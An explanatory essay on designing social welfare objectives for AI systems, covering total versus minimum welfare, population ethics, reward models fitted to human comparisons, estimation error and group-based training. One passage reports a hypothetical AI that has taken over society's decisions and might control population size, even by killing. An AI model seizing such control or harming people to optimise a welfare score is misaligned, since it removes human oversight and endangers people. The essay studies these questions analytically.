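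The system can easily detect these refusals in advance by checking, for each option it rejects, whether every affected person would have had higher expected welfare than under the option it chose. The designer can then look at what caused the refusal. If better information would identify the people who would lose, as with the hidden genetic condition, refusing may be right, and it may be worth getting that information first. If nobody could identify them and the refusal depends mainly on the size of the population, the designer has probably put the wrong weight on the minimum.

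## When choices change who exists

Every option so far has contained the same people, but some policies also affect who will ever live. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber mention climate policy, which changes future death rates, and public education, which changes birth rates, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. To score such policies, an objective needs a value for an additional person, and rules that rank outcomes the same way for every fixed group of people can assign different values to adding one. The zero of the welfare scale now matters too. It marks a neutral life, with lives worth living above it and lives not worth living below it.

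### Total or average welfare

Total welfare is the average multiplied by the number of people, so for a fixed group, the option with the highest total also has the highest average. Adding people can raise one while lowering the other. If ten people each have a welfare of 10, the total is 100 and the average is 10. Adding an eleventh person at 6 raises the total to 106 but lowers the average to about 9.6. A designer therefore has to choose between total and average welfare, and testing a system on a fixed group will not show which one it uses.

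Even when the objective uses total welfare, adding a good life can lower the score, because it can lower the minimum. Under T + 2·min, ten people at 10 score 120. Adding an eleventh at 6 gives 106 + 12 = 118. The newcomer needs to be at about 6.67 or higher to avoid lowering the score. More generally, if the minimum has weight b, a newcomer who becomes the worst-off person lowers the score when their welfare is below b/(1 + b) times the previous minimum.

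Adding two newcomers at 6 raises the score to 124, because the second adds to the total without lowering the minimum any further. So the system would not add one such person but would add two.

For a fixed group, adding a constant to the prioritarian curve g changes every option's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. When the number of people differs between options, the constant can change the ranking, because it determines whether a new person raises or lowers the total. The square root is zero at a welfare of zero and positive above it, so every life worth living adds to the score. The logarithm is negative below 1, so a life at 0.5 subtracts from it. The curve −1/w is negative for every positive w, so a system that maximised its sum would treat each additional person as a loss, however well their life went. A designer who reuses a curve from a fixed-group problem should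 therefore check where it is negative.

### Lives barely worth living

Total utilitarianism implies what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, defines it as the claim that for any world full of happy people, a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. This follows because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed total. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, but many treat it as a reason to look for another theory.

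Giving extra weight to the minimum does little to stop an objective from favoring a huge population with very low welfare over a small, well-off one. Under T + 2·min, where T is total welfare and min is the welfare of the worst-off person, ten people at 10 score 120 and 1,200 people at 0.1 score 120.2. Total welfare alone favors the larger population once it exceeds 1,000 people, so the extra weight raises that threshold by only about 200. An inequality term doesn't help either, because everyone within each population has the same welfare.

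Giving priority to the worse off reduces the number of people with low welfare needed to reach the repugnant conclusion. If an objective adds up the square roots of people's welfare, ten people at welfare 100 score 100, while 101 people at welfare 1 score 101. The larger population ranks higher with about a tenth of the total welfare. A utilitarian would prefer a population at welfare 1 only if it had more than 1,000 people.

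*The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* (Francis, 2022) argues against prioritarianism on the grounds that it can favour spreading less welfare over more people. It is plausible that ten people at welfare level 49 are better than five at 100 and five at 0, but much less plausible that they are better than five at 100 with nobody else in existence. In the second comparison, the smaller population has more total and average welfare, and just as much equality. Yet summing the square roots of each person's welfare favours the larger population, by 70 to 50.

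### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is a critical level, the welfare a new life must exceed to make the world better. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) describe a family of such rules in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. The simplest adds up each person's welfare minus the critical level. If that level is 5, a person with welfare of 0.1 lowers the total by 4.9, so no number of such people can outweigh ten people at 10.

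The drawback is that the rule can rank adding a miserable life above adding good ones. Twenty new people at 4 lower the score by 20, while one new person at −10 lowers it by only 15. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. The rule also leads to a milder repugnant conclusion just above the critical level, since 501 people at 5.1 outrank ten at 10. Raising the critical level makes that result easier to accept, because the lives in question are better, but it also leaves more good lives below the level, where adding them lowers the score.

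By contrast, T + b·min avoids the sadistic conclusion. If everyone starts above zero, adding only good lives leaves the score above the original total T, and adding only bad lives pushes it below T. Including an inequality term can bring the sadistic conclusion back. With ten people at 10, b = 2 and c = 0.05, adding four people at 1 gives a score of 88, while adding one person at −1 gives 91.5. Adding the one person whose life isn't worth living ranks higher because adding the four people creates more pairs with a large gap.

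Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted utilitarianism takes another route. It lists people from worst-off to best-off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks at every place. Gustafsson and colleagues write it as

β·w₍₁₎ + β²·w₍₂₎ + β³·w₍₃₎ + …

where β is between 0 and 1 and w₍₁₎ is the lowest level. At β = 0.9 the weights add up to less than 9 however many people there are, so no population at 0.1 can score more than 0.9. Ten people at 10 score 58.6. The repugnant conclusion doesn't arise.

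But a new person near the bottom pushes everyone above them into a place with a smaller weight. Adding someone at 6 to the ten people at 10 lowers the score to 58.2. Adding two people at 1 lowers it to 49.2, which is worse than adding one person at −1, at 51.9. In a very large population at 10, nearly any newcomer below 10 counts as a loss, and a newcomer at the top hardly counts at all. (The weight at the 101st place is about 0.00002.)

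An objective based on the average avoids the repugnant conclusion more simply, because a population whose members all have the same welfare scores the same at any size. Suppose the objective is three quarters of the average plus one quarter of the minimum. Ten people at 10 score 10, and adding an eleventh at 9 lowers the score to about 9.7, although the newcomer has an excellent life and nobody else is affected. The opposite error is more disturbing. If ten people are at −10, adding ten more at −9 raises the score from −10 to about −9.6, so creating ten lives of suffering counts as an improvement because they are slightly less bad than the existing ones.

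Scoring only the people alive at each moment brings back Hibbard's problem with the minimum. Under T + 2·min, the death of the eleventh person, whose welfare is 6, would raise the score from 118 back to 120. Blackorby and colleagues remove this incentive by measuring welfare over whole lives. An early death then lowers a person's level but leaves them in the count, so if it cut the eleventh person's lifetime welfare from 6 to 3, the score would fall to 109. A similar problem can arise without any births or deaths, since a service that scores only its current users can improve its average by driving away the unhappy ones.

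More complicated rules can avoid both conclusions. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) constructs one by combining a bounded transformation of a prioritarian-style sum with variants of the geometric mean. The bound limits how much adding people can raise the sum. But the paper concludes that no rule satisfies every desirable axiom when populations vary, so some axioms must be weakened or rejected.

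### Adding people, then equalising

Huemer uses changing populations to argue against egalitarianism and prioritarianism even for fixed groups, and Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Egalitarianism Is False*, restated the argument in March 2026. It compares three worlds. Huemer's groups contain a million people each, but one person per group is enough to see how the argument works:

| World | First person | Second person | Total | T + min | Sum of square roots |
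|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 101 | does not exist | 101 | 202 | 10.0 |
| Mixed | 102 | 1 | 103 | 104 | 11.1 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 14.1 |

1. Mixed is better than Small. The first person gains a unit, and the second has a life worth living.
2. Small is better than Equal. It has higher total and average welfare, and neither world contains any inequality.
3. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. So Mixed is better than Equal.

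Both worlds in the conclusion contain the same two people. Anyone who gives substantial weight to equality or to the worse off would choose Equal, where total welfare is three units lower but the second person has 50 instead of 1. They must therefore reject one of the steps.

T + min rejects the first step, and the sum of square roots rejects the second. T + b·min always accepts the second step because the better world there has both the higher total and the higher minimum. It can rank Equal above Mixed only if it also ranks Small above Mixed.

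An egalitarian can reply that the second person's existence introduces an inequality, while Small has none. But that reply implies that Small is better than Mixed, even though the only person in Small is worse off there than in Mixed. Huemer thinks this is harder to accept than ordinary levelling down, because it also deprives the disadvantaged of worthwhile lives. An egalitarian can deny that never existing deprives anyone of anything. Huemer answers that Mixed is still better for the first person and at least no worse for the second.

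He also considers an egalitarian who cares about inequality only within a fixed group and therefore accepts the first step. Most egalitarians want to end poverty by helping the poor, not by preventing their existence. Limiting the concern to a fixed group doesn't answer the full argument, because Mixed and Equal contain the same people.

Another reply to the first step is that a life at 1 falls below the critical level. *Egalitarianism Is False* responds that the newcomer could instead be slightly above that level, whatever it is. If the critical level is 5, adding 5 to every level in the table would give Equal a total of 110 and Small a total of 106, so the second step would lose its support. But a critic can restore the argument with a different example: one person at 1,000, then two people at 1,001 and 6, then both at 499.

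Prioritarians have more trouble with the first step. They care about how well off each person is in absolute terms, so they can't complain about the gap between the two people in Mixed. Francis extends their usual separability condition to changing populations, so that people who are unaffected, including people who might not have existed, never influence a ranking. It follows that if adding someone at 50 ever made a world worse, it would always do so. He then compares three populations, to which the numbers here are an illustration:

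- one person at −0.01
- that person at −0.01 and another at 50
- both people at 0.01

If adding a life at 50 always makes things worse, the second population is worse than the first. The first is worse than the third, because the first contains only a bad life and the third only good ones. So the third is better than the second, which means that raising one person's welfare by 0.02 justifies lowering the other's by almost 50. The same holds for even smaller gains. Only someone who gives absolute priority to people whose welfare is below zero could accept this.

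Prioritarians with a critical level can resist, because they deny that good lives are always better than bad ones. Francis replies that they should still prefer excellent lives to bad ones, and that this weaker claim leads to the same problem at higher levels of welfare. In his example, one person has a welfare of 100 and another has 1,001. Prioritarians would presumably prefer both to be at 500, even though that lowers total welfare by more than 100. If adding the person at 100 doesn't make the world worse, two people at 500 must be better than, or at least not worse than, one person at 1,001.

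Prioritarians can respond, as Parfit does, that their principles apply only when the same people exist in every outcome, and that other cases need other principles. Francis thinks this still counts against prioritarianism, since total utilitarianism covers those cases without favouring thinly spread welfare. The restriction is also of limited use to a designer, because a system that compares populations of different sizes needs a score for them. Rejecting the third step would be no better for an optimiser, because it could leave no best option.

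The remaining option is to accept the result and prefer Equal to Small. Francis finds this unattractive but concedes that every consistent theory of population has some unattractive implication. A prioritarian sum also has advantages here. If it assigns a value of zero to a life at welfare zero, creating one person at 10 and another at −10 is bad overall, whereas under total utilitarianism it is neutral.

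Huemer defends his premises partly by pointing out that they appeal to people of all political views, while egalitarian intuitions are more common on the left. He also counts eight theories of population under which the second step holds. But prioritarianism isn't one of them, and he concedes that the step fails under the version that sums priority-weighted welfare. His argument shows that concern for equality or the worse off has unwelcome implications once populations can change. It is less successful at showing that these implications justify abandoning that concern, since total utilitarianism avoids them only by accepting the repugnant conclusion.

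### When someone may or may not exist

Gustafsson and colleagues argue for sums over combined objectives in a different way. They extend Harsanyi's theorem to changing populations, without assuming that society or individuals follow expected utility theory. Four of their six axioms concern outcomes that are certain. Two of these are anonymity and, within any given population, continuity. The other two are:

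- Any two outcomes can be ranked, even if they contain different numbers of people.
- In at least one case, adding a person at some level of zero or above leaves the outcome equally good.

The fifth is State Dominance, as before. The sixth is new, and they call it Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals. It covers choices that leave unaffected everyone whose existence is uncertain. In such cases, an option is better if it improves the chances of someone who is sure to exist and worsens nobody's. Their example depends on the toss of a fair coin:

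| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7, no Ann |
| Second | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1, no Ann |

If Ann exists, her life is the same under both options. Bob is certain to exist, and the second option is better for him because it gives him an even chance of 9 or 1 rather than 7 or 1. The axiom therefore favours the second option. T + min favours the first, by 8.5 to 6.5, and T + b·min favours the first whenever b is above 1/3. Average welfare also favours the first, by 4 to 3.

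The fifth and sixth axioms together rule out a minimum or a sum of gaps. An earlier example shows why. Under T + 2·min, a pair at (10, 10) ranks above the same pair at (8, 13), but the order reverses if a third person exists at 1. Suppose the third person will exist only if a coin lands heads. One plan gives the pair (8, 13) on heads and (10, 10) on tails, and the other swaps these outcomes.

The first plan has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, so State Dominance implies that it is better. But each member of the pair has the same chances under both plans, and the third person is unaffected, so the sixth axiom implies that the plans are equally good. Both axioms can hold only if the third person's existence never changes how the pair's options rank.

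Together, the six axioms imply that each person contributes g(w) − g(q) to an outcome's score, where w is the person's welfare, q is a critical level, and g is a continuous curve that rises with welfare. The ranking follows the expected total of these contributions. Total utilitarianism is the simplest case, in which g is a straight line and q is zero. The curve may also flatten as welfare rises, which gives a prioritarian sum with a critical level.

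A defender of T + b·min − c·I who scores outcomes ex post would reject the sixth axiom. The objective already lets relations between people affect the ranking, so they can say that Bob's level matters differently when Ann exists. This is consistent but uncomfortable in this example, because Bob gets worse chances and Ann gains nothing. The defender could instead hold that some outcomes with different populations can't be ranked against each other. Gustafsson and colleagues object that climate policy could then be no better than letting temperatures rise, because different people would exist in each case.

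### Two settings for a powerful AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what an AI that had taken over the main decisions of society would do under different social welfare functions. Such a system might be able to redistribute consumption freely and control the size of the population. At each moment, their general function scores a society of N people who consume x₁, … , x_N as

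N^ν · u( [x₁^μ + … + x_N^μ]^(1/μ) )

Here u turns consumption into utility. The inequality setting μ (mu) is at most 1, and lower values mean more aversion to inequality. The population setting ν (nu) runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much the number of people counts. Growiec and Prettner describe three limiting cases, with these consequences:

| Case | μ | ν | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|
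| Benthamite | 1 | 1 | create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living |
| Millian | 1 | 0 | keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing |
| Rawlsian | towards −∞ | 0 | redistribute until everyone consumes the same amount |

The formula doesn't quite produce these cases as written, because it adds up consumption inside the brackets. At μ = 1 and ν = 0 it gives the utility of total consumption, which doesn't fall when more people share the same amount, so the Millian AI would have no reason to keep the population small. At μ = −1, doubling the population while everyone consumes as much as before halves the amount in brackets. The inequality setting therefore also affects how much the system values additional people. Dividing the sum by N corrects this, because the bracketed amount then equals each person's consumption when everyone consumes the same,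 whatever the population size.

The function also measures consumption rather than welfare, so at μ = 1 it leaves out the larger benefit that poorer people usually get from an extra unit of consumption. A designer with welfare numbers can apply the corrected formula to them directly. The score is then N^ν · e, where e is the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution.

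In this form, ν determines how many people with welfare 0.1 would outrank ten people with welfare 10. It takes more than 1,000 at ν = 1, as under total utilitarianism, more than 100,000 at ν = 0.5, and more than 10²¹ at ν = 0.1. Some number is always enough unless ν = 0, and then the score has the faults of an average.

Both ν and μ affect whether adding a person raises the score. With ν = 0.5, ten people at 10 score 31.6. Adding an eleventh at 6 raises the score to 32.0 if μ = 1, but lowers it to 31.3 if μ = −1. A designer who lowered μ from 1 to −1 only to give inequality more weight would also make adding that person count as a loss.

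Growiec and Prettner expect that even an AI aligned in principle with human well-being would use settings that some people would not choose, and that bad outcomes for many people would remain plausible.

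## Getting welfare numbers from human feedback

The examples so far start from known welfare levels. A real system has to estimate them, usually from people's choices between options. Each part of a combined objective needs different information.

### What each term needs

Comparing options by total welfare requires measuring everyone's gains and losses in a common unit. People's scales can start at different points, because adding 5 to all of one person's numbers raises every option's total by 5 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Ranking options by their minimum welfare depends only on who is lower than whom, so stretching everyone's scale in the same way doesn't change that ranking either.

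| Objective | What must be comparable between people | Changes that leave the ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
| T | differences | adding a separate constant for each person; multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number |
| min | levels | any rising transformation, if it is the same for everyone |
| T + b·min − c·I | both | adding the same constant for everyone; multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number |
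| Power curve | both, with a meaningful zero | multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive number |

In the running example of A (10, 10, 10), B (2, 20, 20) and C (7, 12, 17), C scores highest on the objective T + 1.5·min, with 46.5 against 45 for both A and B. Suppose the first person rates generously, and their levels would be half as high on the scale the other two use. C is then (3.5, 12, 17) and scores 37.75, while B is (1, 20, 20) and wins with 42.5. If the first person's recorded levels should instead all be 5 higher, every total rises by 5, but the lowest levels become 10 in A, 7 in B and 12 in C, so the maximin choice changes from A to C.

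An error in one person's unit can produce the same scores as a deliberate priority for the worst-off, and someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell which had produced them. If we multiply the first person's numbers by 2.5, the plain totals are 45, 45 and 46.5, the same scores that T + 1.5·min gave before.

The available comparisons also limit the choice of rule. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, require Strong Pareto, anonymity, and that the ranking of two options depend only on people's welfare in those two. If only differences are comparable, total welfare is the only rule that meets these conditions. If only levels are comparable, leximin is the only rule that also meets separability and a minimal demand for equity. With no comparisons between people at all, Strong Pareto and the condition on pairs of options allow only dictatorship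 by one person. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought that once any comparison between people is possible, levels are no easier to collect than differences.

A curve's settings must also match the scale of the numbers it is applied to. *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?* (Sakamoto, 2021) illustrates this with incomes. If a dollar is worth 100 yen, a curve designed for dollars gives the same ranking in yen if we first divide the yen amounts by 100. Likewise, a designer who changes a welfare scale from 0–10 to 0–100 has to change an exponential curve's λ from 0.2 to 0.02.

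### What a reward model measures

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. They then fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator picks y over y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 75% of annotators prefer one response to another, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log 3, or about 1.1, regardless of how much the annotators care.

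With more responses, the fitted scores rank responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This win rate is called the Borda score, after an 18th-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* proves this for an idealised case in which the developer knows the true preference shares for every pair and can give each response any score. At the best fit, no small change to a single score improves the fit, which happens when each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the responses it might face, equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

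Borda scores can conflict with all three principles at once. Suppose one response gives three people welfare levels of (10, 10, 10), another gives them (0, 11, 11), and each person picks whichever is better for them. Two of the three pick the second, so the reward model scores it higher by log 2, or about 0.69. Yet the second response has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality.

The scores also depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose three of five annotators prefer X to Y. We then add a near-copy of Y that everyone thinks is slightly worse than Y. X now wins 6 of its 10 comparisons and Y wins 7 of its 10, so Y ranks first, although nobody's welfare under X or Y has changed. Language models produce many near-copies like this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but the designer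 has to decide when two responses count as close.

Real reward models also use one set of parameters to score every response. According to the survey, such a model can score one response above another that every annotator prefers, which violates the idea behind Strong Pareto.

Under some conditions, however, Borda is a good guide to total welfare. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, cite earlier proofs that it maximises expected total welfare if all of a voter's utilities are independent draws from the same uniform distribution. With three options and utilities between 0 and 1, a voter's first, second and third choices are then worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average. These values are evenly spaced, like Borda's points.

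Armstrong and Mattei extend this to other objectives. For a sum of logarithms, the best points to give each rank in a large electorate are the average logarithms of utility at that rank. With three options these work out at 1, 0.67 and 0, so an option loses more points by dropping from second to last than from first to second. The minimum, unlike a sum, can't be split into one term per voter. All these results assume that everyone's utilities come from the same distribution, which excludes the people a combined objective is supposed to protect, those who have more at stake than others or do badly whatever the system chooses.

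### One comparison or two

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) ask how much each person has to tell a system before it can pursue a given objective. In their model, each response has d numerical features, and each person has a preference weight for each feature. A response's utility for a person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. When people compare two responses, they pick the one with higher utility, without error. Each person's weights form a vector of length one, and the designer can find two responses whose features differ in any chosen direction.

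One comparison per person is enough to maximise total welfare, because total welfare depends only on the average arrow. If we asked one person about every possible direction, the directions that got a yes would fill the half of a sphere centred on the person's arrow. When we average those directions, the sideways parts cancel, so the result points along the arrow, and its length depends only on d. Asking each of many people about one random direction estimates the average of these results over the population, and dividing by the known length gives the average arrow.

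But one comparison per person can't in general reveal spread. Take the earlier case of a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half and 1 to half. Their totals are equal, and any positive b or c favours the first. Suppose a plain response is worth 2 to everybody, and consider two populations:

- In the first, a long response is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Formality makes no difference, so a formal response is worth 2 to everyone.
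- In the second, a formal response is worth 3 to half and 1 to the rest. Length makes no difference, so a long response is worth 2 to everyone.

If people who don't care choose at random, every comparison splits both populations evenly, so with one answer per person the system can't tell which response divides people.

The problem goes away if each person answers two questions: whether they prefer a long, slightly formal response to a plain one, and whether they prefer a long, slightly informal response to a plain one. In the first population, people who like length say yes to both questions and the others say no to both. In the second, people who like formality say yes only to the first question, and the others say yes only to the second. Each question alone still splits both populations evenly, but no pair of answers occurs in both.

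In general, pairs of answers determine the average product of any two preference weights, and the variance of people's utilities for a response follows from those products. Ge and colleagues prove that pairs determine the whole distribution of arrows. Single answers determine the average of every product of an odd number of weights. They can't determine the averages of even products, such as squares, because two people with opposite arrows have the same even products but give opposite answers to every question, which cancel out. Every even product splits into two odd ones, for example a₁²a₂² into a₁ and a₁a₂², so two answers from the same person determine its average. The odd and even averages together determine the distribution.

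Asking each person one question is also enough if the question is whether they strongly prefer one response to another, meaning that the gap in utility exceeds a fixed threshold. Half the first population strongly prefers the long response to the plain one, and nobody strongly prefers the formal one. This method works for almost every threshold, and for any threshold between 0 and 1 in the case of the mean and variance. In practice, it also requires "strongly" to mean the same thing to everyone, which brings back the problem of comparing people.

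The number of people needed grows at very different rates depending on what is being estimated. Ge and colleagues show that a number proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate the mean with an error below ε. Estimating the averages used to calculate the variance takes few additional people if each person answers two questions. For products of three weights, the number guaranteed to be enough grows with d² if each person answers three questions, but with (d + 1)¹¹ if each answers only two. With ten features (d = 10), (d + 1)¹¹ is about 285 billion, before any other factors. These are upper limits, and a better method might need far fewer people, but so far the result about the whole distribution mainly shows what is possible in principle.

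A designer with only the mean and variance can maximise the mean minus α times the standard deviation, which Ge and colleagues call risk-adjusted welfare. The divisive response then scores 2 − α and the other scores 2. But with N people, the score satisfies Strong Pareto only if α is below 1/√(N − 1), or about 0.1 for 100 people. At α = 1, for example, raising one person from 1 to 9 while two others stay at 1 lowers the score from 1 to about −0.1. The minimum and the sum of gaps can satisfy Strong Pareto with suitable weights, but they also depend on the shape of the distribution, not just its variance.

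### Why total welfare can still be out of reach

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also reports a result that seems to contradict the first theorem. Comparisons can't reliably identify even the option with the most total welfare unless the probability of choosing an option is linear in the utility gap. This is a different condition from the one in Ge and colleagues' model, where utility is linear in a response's features. When the probability is linear in the gap, the share of people who choose an option reveals the average gap. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens at both ends, so a huge gap produces almost the same answers as a large one.

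*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a case in which 70% of people gain 1 from a new response and the other 30% lose some larger amount. If they lose 10, the average change is −2.3, but Bradley–Terry annotators choose the new response 51.2% of the time. They would choose it equally often if everybody gained 0.047. A reward model fitted to either population scores the new response higher. If the losers lost 100, the average change would be −29.3, but annotators would choose the new response almost as often.

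The two results rest on different assumptions. The negative result allows any strength of preference and considers a single pair of responses. Ge and colleagues fix the length of every arrow, so a weak interest in one feature implies a stronger interest in others, and they let the designer ask about every direction. Without the fixed length, their method no longer finds the average, because someone who never makes errors would give the same answers if their arrow were ten times as long. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a longer arrow makes choices more consistent, but its influence on the estimate is still bounded.

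Aouad and colleagues calculate how this distorts a standard reward model when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The model weights people by how unpredictable their choices are, so people with the most at stake get the least weight. For a single comparison, the weight is 0.25 for a person who is indifferent and about 0.007 for a person whose utilities for the two responses differ by 5.

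Their alternative, the sign estimator, scores a model only by how often it predicts people's choices correctly. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, because the majority's choice in each pair then also has the higher average. In a test that didn't impose this symmetry, using simulated people modelled on real users, disagreement with the true ranking fell from 12% to 8%. But symmetry rules out the 70–30 case, and a ranking alone doesn't provide a total to weigh against the minimum.

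Treating everyone's preferences as equally strong is also an ethical choice, because a person whose housing depends on a system's answers then counts the same as someone who is idly curious. Estimating the strength of preferences from the data has its own bias, because a careful annotator gives more consistent answers than a careless one and so appears to have stronger preferences.

Comparisons also don't measure how well someone's life is already going. If one person is 5 units worse off than another under every response, those 5 units cancel in every comparison. A minimum based on comparisons therefore picks out the person who likes a response least, who may be rich and healthy. A designer who wants to give priority to people whose lives go worst needs data on welfare levels from another source.

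Health economists measure welfare levels with surveys about hypothetical choices. If someone is indifferent between ten years in a state of ill health and seven in perfect health, that state counts as 0.7. In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy (2026) describe the scale, on which being dead is 0, perfect health is 1, and some states may fall below 0. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is supposed to be worth as much as one from 0.6 to 0.8. The scale has a meaningful zero and a unit, but adding up different people's numbers still assumes that the difference between being dead and being in perfect health is equally large for everyone.

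### Why errors collect in the minimum

Even good welfare estimates contain errors, which affect the minimum much more than the average. Suppose 100 people all have a welfare of 10, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the estimates is usually within 0.2 of the truth. The lowest estimate averages about 7.5, because taking the minimum selects the person with the most negative error. With a million people, the lowest estimate averages about 5.1.

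This can make a system choose worse outcomes that are easier to measure. Suppose a second option puts all 100 people at 9, with errors of only 0.2. Its lowest estimate averages about 8.5, so maximin will usually rank it higher, although everyone would be better off with the first option. On average, T + b·min also ranks the second option higher when b is above about 100. Training on the estimates can make this worse by steering the system towards outcomes whose welfare is overestimated.

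The system may also help the wrong person. If 99 people are at 10 and one is at 8, the person at 8 has the lowest estimate only about a third of the time.

Errors also inflate measured inequality. Among 100 people at the same welfare level, two estimates differ by about 1.13 on average, so summing over the 4,950 pairs gives an I of about 5,600 when the true value is 0. At c = 0.005, this subtracts 28 points from a total of 1,000.

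### Groups, quantiles and shrinkage

One remedy is to replace the welfare of the single worst-off person with a measure that errors affect less. The table gives average estimates when everyone's true welfare is 10 and errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Measure | 100 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest individual | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Lowest average among ten equal groups | 9.5 | 10.0 |
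| Person a tenth of the way up from the bottom | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Average of the worst-off tenth | 8.3 | 8.2 |

Averaging welfare scores by group works best here because individual errors cancel. But a group average can hide the person who most needs help. If nine people score 10 and one scores 2, the group's average is 9.2. Group averages therefore work better when disadvantaged people share a known characteristic, such as language or disability, than when they are spread across groups.

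Quantile welfare scores an outcome by the welfare of the person at a chosen rank, such as a tenth of the way up from the bottom. Manski and Mullahy point out that this requires only ordinal welfare, so it doesn't matter how far apart the levels are. A lower quantile expresses more aversion to inequality, and the minimum is the limiting case. The error no longer grows with the population, but it doesn't disappear.

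The drawback of using a quantile as the score is that it counts only the welfare of the person at the chosen rank. Everyone below that rank could fall to zero without changing the score, and moving a unit from the person at that rank to someone at the bottom can lower it. Manski and Mullahy describe a version that breaks ties with a second quantile, then a third, but this doesn't help when the first quantiles differ. The average welfare of the worst-off tenth avoids these faults. It is slightly more sensitive to error than the quantile, and it requires differences in welfare to be comparable as well as levels.

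Shrinkage keeps individuals in the picture by pulling each estimate towards the average. The usual formula keeps a share of each person's distance from the average equal to

true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If people's true levels have a standard deviation of 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the formula keeps 4/5 of each estimate's distance from the average. With an average of 10, someone measured at 4 moves up to 5.2. If everyone is really at 10, the estimates vary only because of errors, so the formula moves them nearly all the way back to 10.

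Shrinkage is most useful when some people's estimates are less reliable than others', because it moves the less reliable ones further toward the average. When all estimates are equally reliable, it keeps everyone in the same order, so it doesn't help identify the worst-off person. Shrinkage also understates real disadvantage. Someone who is truly at 4 will appear on average at 5.2, which makes helping them look less urgent.

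To apply the formula, a designer has to know how large the errors are. They can estimate this by measuring the same people twice, because if a person's welfare hasn't changed, the two estimates differ only through error. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't keep annotator identifiers. A developer who kept them, in a form that protects privacy, could link answers from the same person and estimate both the errors and the spread of preferences, often without asking any extra questions.

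## Training and auditing a system on a combined objective

To train a language model on a combined objective, a developer divides the users into groups, fits a reward model for each group, and combines the groups' rewards into one score per response. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. If the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can shift a lot of probability from one response to another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that training can then magnify small mistakes in how the developer combined people's preferences.

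### From groups to one score

The groups can come from known characteristics, such as country or language, or from the choices people make. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) take the second approach in *MaxMin-RLHF*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices. They then refit each model to its own annotators and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. In a test with simulated users from two groups, the method had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The developer still has to choose the number of groups, and if that number is too low, the method may merge a small group with unusual needs into a larger one.

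Comparisons don't reveal the level of each group's reward, so the developer also has to give the groups' rewards a common starting point before taking a minimum. One way is to measure each group's gain over the same starting model. The minimum then protects the group that gains least, which may be the group the starting model already served best.

Group averages can also distort the total. If one group has 90 members and another has 10, weighting the group averages equally makes each member of the small group count nine times as much as each member of the large one. To get T, the developer has to multiply each group's average by its size and add the results. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out that anyone who uses an unweighted average has already taken a position on how value should be distributed. Even training a classifier for plain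 accuracy means treating a correct prediction as equally valuable to everyone.

After training, the developer should report total welfare, the lowest level and inequality separately, because very different outcomes can have the same combined score. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, the outcomes (10, 10, 10) and (4, 12, 24) both score 40.

### Each step or the whole episode

Many systems serve the same people repeatedly. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over an episode, a sequence of steps such as a conversation or a week of decisions. The obvious approach is therefore to calculate T + min at every step and add the results. The table compares this, for two users and two steps, with adding up each person's welfare before calculating T + min.

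| Plan | First step | Second step | T + min, summed per step | T + min, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Equal shares | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Same winner | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The per-step score ranks equal shares above taking turns, although both users end up with 1 if they take turns and only 0.8 if they share. It also ranks taking turns no higher than giving everything to the same person twice. This happens because a different person can be lowest at each step, so the sum of the steps' minimums can be smaller than the lowest final total, but never larger. A per-step inequality term has the same problem, because it counts a gap of 1 at each step even when the two gaps cancel.

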